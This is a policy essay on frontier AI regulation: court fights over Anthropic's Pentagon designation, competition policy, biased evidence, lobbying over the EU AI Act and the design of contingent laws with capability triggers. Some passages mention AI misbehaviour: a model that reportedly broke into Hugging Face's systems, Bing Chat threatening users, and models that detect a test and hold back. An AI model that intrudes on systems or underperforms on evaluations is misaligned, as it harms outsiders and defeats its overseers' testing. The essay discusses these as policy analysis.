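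Anthropic won one court challenge and lost another. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

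The Pentagon has a fair point that an army should be able to choose its suppliers and that a private company should not decide how a country fights. A general safety law for frontier models might not have settled the dispute, which was about military use. But a statute on military AI could have specified in advance which uses were forbidden and what a supplier could refuse. Without one, the government used a power meant for untrustworthy suppliers against a company that had openly stated its conditions.

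The court's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the accord. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Four days later Amodei signed the accord, which asks developers to monitor their models in use and stop them from hacking. A company can hardly do that without some continuing influence over its models. Clear rules could specify when a developer must keep that control and when it must hand it to the customer.

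This kind of discretion also affects how voluntary the commitments are. A developer that depends on federal contracts or fears a designation has reasons to sign an accord, and to avoid criticising it, that have little to do with safety. Companies facing the threats that Wu defended at least knew what a regulator expected of them. Unwritten expectations are much harder to comply with. After the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton can monitor AI companies closely, but Congress has not given him a frontier safety law to enforce.

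Courts may make the first federal or state rules for rogue agents by deciding individual lawsuits. Duball describes a class action in San Francisco that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-fraud law in the Hugging Face attack, and argues that the company can't defend itself by saying its models acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share sale. So the absence of rules has a downside for developers too, although they may prefer it to the rules they would get.

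### What the new Congress could do

The Congress that voters elected on 3 November 2026 takes office in January 2027. The day before the vote, Lorica expected proposals on frontier developers to get a more serious hearing if Democrats won at least one chamber. Ten days after the vote, Londono wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that members of the new Congress had shown an appetite for "heavy-handed" regulation. But any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who wants a light touch. Londono hopes this will push both sides towards a modest law.

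Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. A party with a bare House majority of 218 would need 72 votes from the other party. Congress therefore seems unable to enact a strict licensing law before the next presidential election, unless another incident changes many Republicans' minds.

Congress can do some things without the president. A committee can question executives in public and demand internal documents, such as the emails about testing at OpenAI. Hearings would not create duties for developers, but they could give legislators some of the evidence that the accord leaves with company boards. Either chamber can also refuse to pass a bill that bars state laws without replacing them.

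If the two sides agree on a law, it will probably cover incident reporting and security during training. Lorica considers training security the least controversial of the current proposals, and he also supports a duty to report serious incidents with internal models. He is more doubtful about a pause on self-improving AI, because nobody has defined it well enough to enforce, and about compulsory insurance, because insurers have little history on which to base prices.

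A federal copy of SB 53, as in OpenAI's plan, could have missed the Hugging Face attack, as the original did, and California would have lost the power to correct its own definition. Congress could avoid this by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outsider's systems without permission, or by making the federal law a minimum that states may exceed.

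## Whether the plea of immaturity protects those with power

Companies that frontier rules would bind often give the same reasons for waiting as cautious governments do. Critics suspect that the plea of immaturity mainly protects those companies. The suspicion combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- Delay lets a few companies entrench their market power.
- Companies control the evidence that others need to judge whether the field is mature.
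- Companies plead immaturity selectively, when a rule would cost them something.

### Delay and market power

Competition authorities have also had to choose between waiting and acting early. In May 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began a review of foundation models, the general models that companies adapt to many uses. The launch document, *AI Foundation Models Initial review*, warned that markets where "a thousand flowers" bloom can later become concentrated.

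Economists had good reasons to expect this in AI. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, start from costs. Training a model is very expensive, but each answer it then produces is cheap. The average cost of an answer is

F/q + c

where F is the cost of training, q is the number of answers sold and c is the cost of producing one answer. Suppose training costs $500 million and each answer costs one cent to produce. A developer that sells a billion answers has an average cost of 51 cents, while one that sells 100 billion has an average cost of 1.5 cents. The small developer can't match the large one's price without losing money. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everybody more cheaply than several can. They expect intense competition among models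 behind the frontier.

The formula leaves out how quickly models go out of date. A leader has to pay F again for each generation, so rivals get repeated chances to overtake it. But the cost of competing in each generation has been rising steeply, and few companies can afford it.

Scale is only part of the problem. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj think control of "complementary assets" will keep rivals out, but they doubt that patents or secrecy will do so for long. These assets are the things a developer needs besides a good idea, including computing power, the capacity to run models for customers, private data and the information that users generate. Azoulay and his colleagues expect newcomers to build applications on other companies' models, much as small firms build apps for smartphones.

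In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, Slawson distinguishes two ways an established company could use such control. In input foreclosure, it withholds something essential from its rivals. For example, a cloud company might deny a developer computing power. In customer foreclosure, it blocks its rivals' route to buyers. The owner of an operating system might do this by favouring its own assistant. Either practice might cause a better model to lose to a worse one whose owner controls key inputs or access to customers.

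### "Go slow, not act now"

The CMA took a monitoring approach to competition. It reported in September 2023 that it was too soon to say whether these dangers would materialise, and proposed principles for companies to follow, such as fair access to computing power and no anti-competitive bundling. A spokesperson told TIME that the authority would "stand ready to intervene where necessary".

ITIF, a think tank that receives funding from large technology companies, advised the CMA to "go slow, not act now". It compared an inquiry into foundation models to an inquiry into search engines in 1996, when AltaVista, Excite, Lycos and Infoseek were popular. Cristina Caffara, a competition economist, thought the CMA was being too cautious. TIME reports that she thought regulators had made the same mistake with digital platforms, and that model developers would be able to abuse their market power.

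ITIF's comparison is a fair warning about predicting winners. Google wasn't yet a company in 1996, so an investigation then would have examined the wrong firms. But several of the companies investing in AI in 2023 already controlled inputs that rivals would need, such as chips, data centres and phones, which AltaVista and Lycos never did. An authority could study that control without guessing who would build the best model. The later history of search also weakens the case for going slow. In September 2026, the CMA (2026) was still revising proposals to let people choose their search provider on Android phones and in the Chrome browser.

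In April 2024, Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said in *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase* that the CMA had begun its work curious and now had "real concerns". She described more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. She also asked whether authorities could have responded faster to the big digital platforms, and answered "almost certainly 'yes'".

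The CMA then used its existing merger control powers to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, as TIME's *Sarah Cardell* recounts. By March 2025 it had concluded that neither partnership qualified for a full investigation under the merger rules. Cardell had warned that some harmful arrangements might fall outside those rules, and that companies might even have designed them to do so. An authority can therefore be ready to intervene and still find that its powers don't cover the case.

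A newer law gives the CMA a better tool. It can designate a company as having "strategic market status", meaning entrenched power in a digital activity, and then set rules for its conduct. The authorities had taken several steps by early December 2026:

- The CMA proposed on 16 October to designate Microsoft for its business software, which more than a million British organisations use, according to Salvador (2026), in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*. The inquiry covers the bundling of products and the position of rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, reports. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final one.
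- The CMA wants Google to include AI assistants on the screens where people choose a search service (Telecompaper's *UK wants Google to add AI assistants to Android, Chrome*). On 5 November it had imposed two other requirements on Google but was still considering this one, according to Wraight (2026), in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*.
- On 30 October the CMA opened an investigation into Meta's terms for businesses. The terms could let Meta use publishers' content for its AI features, as Bot Mutiny's *UK CMA Opens Investigation Into Meta's Commercial Terms* (2026) explains.
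- The French authority issued an opinion on competition among AI agents in July, and co-hosted a G7 meeting on the key inputs to AI on 4 December (Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Most of this work reaches AI through older markets, such as search, office software and social media. That is sensible, because authorities understand those markets and can show who dominates them, but it is also late. Three years after the CMA's first report, the Microsoft designation and the Google choice screen were both still proposals.

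### The case that partnerships help

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes a serious case against Caffara's prediction. Barnett (2026) found that most relationships between technology platforms and independent developers are probably an efficient division of labour. Platforms supply money and computing power, and developers supply ideas. Developers usually deal with several platforms, so no single platform can easily shut them out or cut off their rivals. He sees little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage. *The Case Against Preemptive Antitrust in the Generative Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* also finds that capable entrants can generally obtain funding, chips and cloud computing.

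Some events support Barnett. Anthropic took money from both Alphabet and Amazon, which compete in cloud computing. Microsoft and OpenAI moved away from exclusive terms in April 2026, according to a timeline in KubeDojo's *The Monopoly*. DeepSeek, a newcomer, trained R1 with relatively little compute.

Korinek's standard for a competitive market is harder to meet. He told TIME that many models would have to be competing for the lead, and that having many weaker ones doesn't make up for having only a few leaders. In 2023 he and Vipra named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the main developers. All three were still prominent enough to sign the White House accord in 2026. xAI also signed, having entered the market since 2023, but it had the backing of one of the world's richest people. The frontier has therefore stayed concentrated, though OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies rather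 than old technology giants. The giants have kept their influence partly by investing in them.

This evidence does not prove that delaying *safety* rules entrenches anyone, since a duty to report incidents would not give a small developer chips or customers. The CMA's history mainly supports early competition enforcement, and a merger ruling would not make a model safer. The link between delayed safety law and market power is less direct. A company that has grown rich in the meantime can resist a later law more effectively, and Vipra and Korinek list regulatory capture among the possible effects of concentration.

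Competition policy can't replace safety rules either. Korinek warned in the same interview that encouraging competition while safety regulation lags could make safety worse. Companies in a close race have reason to release models sooner and test them less.

### Who produces the evidence

A government that waits for better evidence has to get it from somebody. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the evidence about AI is biased in ways that favour delay. The paper doesn't object to evidence, but it argues that requiring a high standard of proof for every kind of rule makes that proof harder to collect.

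Part of the bias comes from what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. The episode did little harm, but researchers lost a chance to learn why a careful company's model behaved so badly.

Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer might use the document in court. An engineer's email reporting a fault could make the company liable for it. A company that follows this advice can truthfully say it has few records of harm. A reporting duty changes that incentive only if staying silent costs the company more than disclosing, which is doubtful when fines are as modest as those in SB 53.

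Other gaps come from the difficulty of measuring harm rather than from secrecy. Researchers can easily see whether a model insults an ethnic group, but they have more trouble detecting subtler associations between groups and character traits. Casper and colleagues also cite a study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly measured a model's general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

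A good record can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. Similarly, an AI model with a one in ten chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 59% chance of getting through five years without one, so five years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the yearly risk was zero.

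The last source of bias is who does the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. An earlier study that Casper and colleagues cite found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had worked for or received money from large technology companies. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers and found that they stressed performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles.

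Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which asked for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies. Five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI firms, had company ties that the article did not list. The publishers later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what those affiliations were. Readers should have known about these ties. But the article's request was narrower than the criticism suggests, because a requirement to report incidents is hardly a highly committal policy.

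### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the cases left out

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with earlier campaigns over tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three anonymous quotations, which are hard to tell apart, and invite readers to guess the subject of each. In one, a cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Another comes from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from the 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

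The situations were different, even though the wording was similar. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so people who demanded more evidence the following year were ignoring evidence that already existed. In 2024, the members of Congress were right that nobody had shown that a frontier model had caused mass casualties. But, as with Newsom's veto, that lack of evidence was a weaker reason to reject the bill's audits and incident reports.

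The precedents are also a selective sample, because the danger proved real in all of them (tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change). They omit gene splicing, where scientists acted before they had evidence of harm and later found the laboratory work generally safe. Anyone who studied only cases where the danger was real would conclude that people who ask for proof are always wrong. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came close to that conclusion when he wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The biologists of the 1970s are a counterexample, since they asked for proof and later obtained it.

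A sound reply to Casper and colleagues is that weak evidence produces bad rules as well as bad delays. If regulators can't measure a danger, they may ban the wrong thing or require a test that dangerous models pass. Casper and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak science can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to *adopt* process rules.

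The online version of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* lists 15 measures, from registering frontier models to protecting whistleblowers, and answers two objections. Companies may complain about the burden, but the leading developers have already promised some of the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. Companies may also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded people, and that a democracy should not avoid information for that reason.

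The second answer is convincing, but the first is slightly too simple. Casper and colleagues call the cost of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, which may be true for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars but not for everyone who might cross a compute threshold as chips get cheaper. Costs also differ among process rules, since registration is much cheaper than an outside assessment of every model. Knowing whether a rule governs process or substance therefore helps predict its cost, but the cost still has to be estimated.

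### What companies said about the EU's AI Act

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Congress to regulate AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *The EU AI Act* records that OpenAI also warned it might leave the EU if the terms of the AI Act proved too restrictive. A company can want one law and dislike another without contradiction, but Altman had suggested that the US government license the most capable models, a heavier measure than most of what the EU was considering. Anyone who supported those licences would find it difficult to argue that the technology was too immature for the EU's risk assessments.

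OpenAI stayed in Europe and later signed the Code of Practice. Google delayed its chatbot Bard in the EU by two months over privacy law, then released it with better safeguards. Legislators should consider both outcomes when a developer threatens to leave, though a smaller developer with fewer lawyers might actually do so.

More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and Renault, also signed an open letter against the draft, fearing it would undermine Europe's competitiveness and drive innovative companies and investors abroad. The companies that the Berkman Klein Center names are mostly customers for frontier models, not developers, so they had little to gain from protecting OpenAI. Their letter is better evidence of a real worry about costs than of a plot by the leading developers. Nor is it mainly a plea of immaturity, because costs would matter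 just as much in a mature field.

The most consequential intervention came in November 2023, late in the negotiations, when the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct, with no penalties at first but possible penalties later if developers broke their promises. They argued that the risks lay in how people used AI, not in the technology itself. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become an adviser to Mistral, spoke publicly against strict rules for foundation models.

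The national interest is plain enough. In February 2024, shortly after the member states approved the final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had heard that lighter rules would help Europe compete with companies like Microsoft. The deal does not show that Mistral's arguments about cost were false, since a small developer that needs computing power may have few other places to get it, which is the problem Vipra and Korinek describe.

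The proposal also had more merit than its motive might suggest. The EU eventually relied on a code of practice, and for the first year it imposed no fines on model developers. But the three governments would have left out the legal duty behind the code and a fixed date for penalties. Without those, the Commission could not have demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

### Political money in the United States

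American companies and investors have supported their views with much larger sums. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political funds.

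Anthropic also funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two figures suggest that opponents of state rules have a funding advantage of at least five to one, although their figure is a total of pledges from many backers and Anthropic's is a single gift.

Such spending shows that the backers expected regulation to affect them a great deal, but not that they called the field immature while believing otherwise. Leading the Future argued mainly for one national framework and for American leadership in AI, and a person could sincerely want both. The campaign against Bores is more telling. Concern that the evidence is still too thin doesn't easily explain it, because the RAISE Act, which he sponsored, mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

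Critics often say companies are selective in another way, describing AI as ready for the whole economy when they sell it but as unready when a legislator proposes a rule. They can cite OpenAI, where Altman predicted in 2021 that AI would "do almost everything" and researchers later co-wrote a paper estimating that up to 49% of workers could eventually have at least half their tasks exposed to language models. Vipra and Korinek thought such predictions from the company were reason enough for authorities to pay close attention.

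This criticism holds only if the company makes both statements about the same thing. A product can be useful while the science of testing it for rare dangers is still poor, just as medical software helped patients long before anyone validated it properly. But a company contradicts itself if it assures hospitals that a model is reliable and then tells a regulator that nobody can measure reliability.

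### The social media precedent

Many people who oppose waiting have social media in mind. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, finds that generative AI and social media both began with "limited, lagging regulation and large inflows of money". Users of both see a simple screen and have little idea how the system behind it decides what to show them.

The social media precedent is most useful on access to data. Social media companies at first decided what outsiders could study. Some let researchers use parts of their data, but these arrangements had many flaws. In 2022, academics who had struggled to get or keep access formed a coalition to defend independent research. The EU later made audits compulsory for the largest platforms. By then the companies had billions of users, and regulators were trying to work out the effects of decisions made years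 earlier. In 2026, frontier developers similarly chose what METR and other evaluators could see.

The comparison with social media is weaker on market power. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but a chatbot user can switch to another without persuading anyone else to move. Appel points out, though, that both learn their users' habits and preferences, which makes leaving less attractive over time. If an assistant manages someone's work and correspondence, replacing it could become quite difficult. A rule that let users take their data with them would burden companies little now and be harder to introduce once they had built their products around keeping that data.

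Appel also limits the comparison with social media. Her paper is mainly about content, such as political bias and harmful material, and she notes that AI may be far more destructive than social media and harder to audit. The history of social media is therefore a better guide to how companies handle evidence than to models that break into computers.

### Early rules can protect incumbents too

The objection that waiting protects powerful companies also applies to early rules, because established companies can use regulation to keep others out. Azoulay and colleagues include safety and governance procedures among the assets that could protect the leading developers. Compliance costs burden small developers most, and a company that helped write a standard will probably already meet it. In 2024, Cardell welcomed the development of safety rules but warned that the largest technology companies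 were heavily involved, and that the results must not "act as a blocker for innovators and challengers".

Of the early binding rules, licensing carries the clearest risk of protecting incumbents. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to hold a licence. TIME observed that this proposal was strongly in tension with promoting powerful open models, which the CMA had found would limit the leading developers' ability to abuse their position. But open models also make dangerous abilities available to everyone, so licensing might protect the public as well as incumbents.

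Vipra and Korinek suggest that concentration could have some benefits for safety. A company without close rivals has less reason to rush, and it suffers more of the harm from an accident that damages the whole industry. But if the whole economy relied on one model, a single flaw could spread everywhere. They propose keeping the market open to challengers and regulating the leading developers somewhat like utilities, with standards for safety, price and access.

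Competition authorities have not settled how to treat cooperation on safety. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official said enforcers would need to hear more about potential collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. This matters for plans such as Anthropic's, in which leading developers would agree to slow down together, because antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. If the government set the limit instead, and admitted new companies on the same terms, the companies would have less chance to turn a safety measure into a cartel.

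Regulatory capture can therefore produce a rule as easily as prevent one. A company may prefer no law while it is growing and a costly law once it leads. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and asked California for more regulation in 2026, though the attack on Hugging Face explains the change at least as well as capture does. The details of a proposal are usually better evidence of capture than a company's general attitude to regulation. A duty that applies mainly to the largest developers is unlikely to keep small ones out, whoever supports it.

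### Governments are not neutral either

Governments also want investment, military advantage and successful national companies. Critics of the companies sometimes overlook this and write as if governments would act for the public once they stopped listening to lobbyists. France's position in 2023 was partly about Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that by the time France hosted the summit in June 2026, it was also expecting up to €75 billion from SoftBank for data centres.

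In Britain the pressure reached the competition authority. The CMA's *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI* (2024), published seven months after Cardell spoke of "real concerns", warned that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" could hold back innovation and growth. Two months later, ministers who wanted regulators to do more for growth replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The CMA still went on to open cases against Microsoft and Meta, but the change showed that how long a regulator waits to act may depend on its ministers as well as on the state of the market.

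Governments can also move quickly when they believe their own interests are at stake. In June 2026, less than two weeks after President Trump's order had ruled out mandatory licensing, his administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security concern. Chan (2026) reports in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that Anthropic had to suspend access for all its customers. Perhaps the government had good secret evidence. But the administration was willing to take forceful action on AI at short notice, and considered the technology too immature only for general rules that would also limit its own discretion.

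Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the need to build more AI capacity and diversify its sources. The European Commission had already presented a package to support European technology. Such aims can distort regulation. A government may exempt a company it wants to make a national champion, or write rules that mostly burden foreign companies because it resents their dominance.

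### Telling a pretext from a sound argument

People with a stake in a policy can still be right about it. It is no easier to predict which AI companies will dominate because of who funds ITIF, and aircraft certification could be a good model even though Anthropic has an interest in regulation. Funding also doesn't always determine conclusions. Brookings, which receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, published Vipra and Korinek's case for regulating leading developers like utilities.

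Motive matters more when others can't check a claim. Anyone can examine the argument that a compute threshold misses efficient models, so it hardly matters who makes it. If a developer says its internal tests are too unreliable to publish, outsiders have only its word, and they should give it less weight because the developer benefits from being believed. The same applies to a minister who cites secret intelligence and to a safety researcher whose funding depends on public concern.

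Some conduct would suggest that a plea of immaturity is a pretext. For each sign, the table gives an example and an innocent explanation that a fair critic would have to rule out.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing rules that would collect the missing evidence | The campaign against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act | The opponents may dislike 50 different state laws more than they dislike reporting |
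| Changing the reason while keeping the conclusion | British ministers first cited poor understanding of the risks, and critics later heard mostly about growth | A government can have several good reasons, and circumstances change |
| Asking for a long-lasting bar on rules because the technology changes too fast | The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 | Its supporters may have expected Congress to pass a national law sooner |
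| Claiming confidence elsewhere about the same question | A developer that assures customers of a reliability it says regulators can't measure | The two statements may concern different risks |
| Doubting a danger in public while accepting it in private | Tobacco companies, whose own researchers knew more than the companies admitted | Staff disagree, and a few documents may not represent a company's view |

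Opposition to evidence-gathering is probably the most useful of these signs, because outsiders can observe it without knowing anyone's thoughts. Someone who sincerely believes that the science is too weak should want better science, and if they reject a reporting duty, they should at least offer a less burdensome way to get it. By this test, the 2025 moratorium looks bad. The British government's record looks mixed, because it paid for serious research at AISI but went more than two years without proposing a legal right to the information AISI needed.

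Private documents would be stronger proof, but they usually emerge late. The public learned mainly through lawsuits in the 1990s how much tobacco companies had known, about three decades after the cancer doctor's testimony. In AI, the nearest equivalent so far is the reported emails about dismissed safety warnings at OpenAI. They suggest that executives put speed ahead of caution, which is troubling, but not that the executives secretly thought the science was settled. The class action over the Hugging Face attack could reveal more documents, since a court can order a company to hand over records it would not volunteer.

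## What turns waiting into readiness to act

Outsiders can check what a government has prepared while it waits, whatever its motives for waiting. To act quickly, it needs a legal right to information about frontier models, staff who can test them, reserve powers, triggers fixed in advance and a date by which it must decide. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that "wait and see" had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" in Britain (speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament).

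The table shows how far four governments had got by December 2026.

| | Legal right to information | Staff able to test models | Reserve powers | Triggers fixed in advance | Date for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Proposed, in the cyber security bill | In place at AISI, but developers choose what it sees | Proposed, in the same bill | Absent; the 2024 conditions only oblige ministers to consider a law | Absent |
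| European Union | In force | In place, but few | In force; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | In force; training compute starts the heavier duties | In force; the AI Act set the dates when duties and powers began |
| California | In force for safety frameworks and incidents, absent for access to models | Absent; SB 53 lets no agency examine a model | Absent | In force, but the Hugging Face attack did not meet the incident threshold | Absent; the legislature gets yearly advice on the compute threshold and need not act on it |
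| US federal government | Absent | In place at CAISI, which tests by agreement | Absent for frontier safety, though national security powers are broad | Absent | Absent |

The EU has the most complete set, although the Commission has yet to use its strongest powers. California receives documents that no agency can check against the models themselves. The bills its legislators proposed on 7 December would impose duties directly, so they are early binding rules rather than powers in reserve. The federal government has shown it can act forcefully against a developer but has not said in advance what would make it do so.

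### Knowing what to ask for

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had to rely on diplomacy to test the most powerful models before release. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that ministers had spent several weeks in talks with developers and the US government to "retain access" for AISI (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The talks worked, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the next generation of models may require more talks, and Britain could lose access if a developer or the US government changed its mind.

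*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) compares voluntary and compulsory requests for information. Voluntary requests are more flexible, but they depend on goodwill, so the companies that share the most may not be the ones a government most needs to hear from. Compulsory requests usually need legislation. Britain already has a precedent in the Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics make businesses such as supermarkets answer surveys for official statistics. British officials cannot yet compel a frontier developer to report that a model has escaped.

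To use a right to information, regulators also need staff who know what to request. Stein and colleagues suggest asking how many people use an application, which industries rely on a model, and how freely an application lets a model use tools such as a web browser. Tests before release cannot supply these facts because they depend on what customers do after release. Officials would have to protect users' privacy, since people tell chatbots about personal matters. They would also learn less about open models, because anyone with suitable hardware can run one without a hosting company that officials could question.

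An agency that collects incident reports but does nothing with them is still only waiting. In healthcare, according to Stein and colleagues, incident reporting works best when it leads to standard corrective actions.

### A law that takes effect later

A legislature can also decide now what should happen later. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, proposes contingent laws, which politicians pass today but take effect only if AI develops in a stated way. He describes several ways to write them. A trigger starts a duty when models reach a set level. A sliding scale makes the duty stricter as models become more capable. A decision tree prepares different laws for different outcomes, such as extra unemployment benefits if job losses mount and better sick leave if employment grows.

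Leading developers have already made voluntary promises to add particular safeguards if their models gain particular dangerous abilities. Skladany considers these promises insufficient because they do not cover every developer, carry no penalties, and let companies decide privately how much safety is enough.

How well a contingent law works depends on details that are easy to overlook. Suppose a legislature requires every developer above a compute threshold, starting immediately, to open its models to a public testing body. It also enacts a second duty that takes effect only when the body certifies that some model can complete, without human help, at least half of a secret set of computer intrusions, each of which would take a skilled person a full working day. From then on, every developer above the threshold must have an independent tester examine each new model before putting it to use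 or releasing it.

The first detail is who certifies that a model has the ability named in the law. Developers know their models best, but they would have a reason to find that a model fell just short. A minister is accountable to voters but may delay for the sake of growth. A technical institute such as AISI seems the best choice, although the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI is not a regulator. The committee also insists that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. The contingent law respects this principle because the legislature has already chosen the ability and the consequence, and the institute decides only whether a model has that ability.

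Giving AISI this role would make developers less willing to volunteer their models, because the result could start a legal duty. The right of access therefore has to apply from the first day, before the trigger is met.

The law must then define what counts as evidence. The institute should test the strongest version of a model, with tools, plenty of computing time and its safety filters off. Otherwise, a developer could submit a weaker version. A test with too few tasks can also miss a model that meets the threshold. Suppose a model's true success rate is 58%, above the required 50%, and its results on different tasks are independent. It would still score below 50% by chance about 12% of the time on a 40-task test, compared with about 1% on a 200-task test. If the developer could take the 40-task test five times with fresh tasks and submit only the lowest score, it would avoid certification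 nearly half the time.

Even a long test can understate a model's abilities if the model detects the test and holds back. A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. The institute should also be able to certify capabilities from real events, since there is little need to test whether models can break into another company's servers once they have done so, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

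A company that disagrees with the finding needs a way to contest it. The institute could send the company the draft and the evidence, except the secret tasks, and allow 14 days for a reply and one retest by different experts. Rivals should also have a right to be heard, because one company's model would trigger the duty for all of them. A court could then review whether the institute had followed the law.

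It matters more whether the duty applies while the court decides. If it doesn't, a company gains from every month of litigation. Keeping the duty in force means developers do some unnecessary testing if the finding was mistaken, which is tolerable. A mistaken ban on release would do much more harm, so a court should be more willing to suspend one.

Finally, the law has to cover the possibility that nobody certifies anything. This may be because no model has reached the threshold, but it may also be because the institute lacks staff, a developer has refused access, or a minister has told the institute to keep quiet. The EU has already had a similar problem, as its Scientific Panel had no members for about ten months.

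The law could therefore require the institute to publish a finding every six months: reached, not reached, or unable to tell. If it published nothing, or was unable to tell twice in a row, the testing duty would start anyway and last a year unless the legislature voted to cancel it. A developer that refused access would have the duty immediately. Some legislators would find this default too strict and prefer a compulsory vote on whether to start the duty. That is reasonable, though a divided legislature may fail to pass anything. The default also fits the earlier worked example, in which acting was the better choice when monitoring was inconclusive.

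The main advantage of such a law is speed. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would grow by about half in the three months that testing, objections and certification might take, and about 28-fold in two years. Britain took more than two years to get from promising a frontier bill to tabling a clause.

### Triggers that miss

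A legislature that writes a trigger into law has to guess which danger will matter. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology governance, give an example from the early days of steam trains. Authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. A contingent railway law of that time might have named suffocation as its trigger, in which case explosions would not have brought it into force.

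California's incident threshold failed in a similar way in 2026 because it counted deaths and dollar losses but not escapes. The best protection is to have different kinds of triggers, any of which starts at least a review. One could be an ability, another a type of incident, and a third a date, which is crude but works even for a danger that nobody foresaw.

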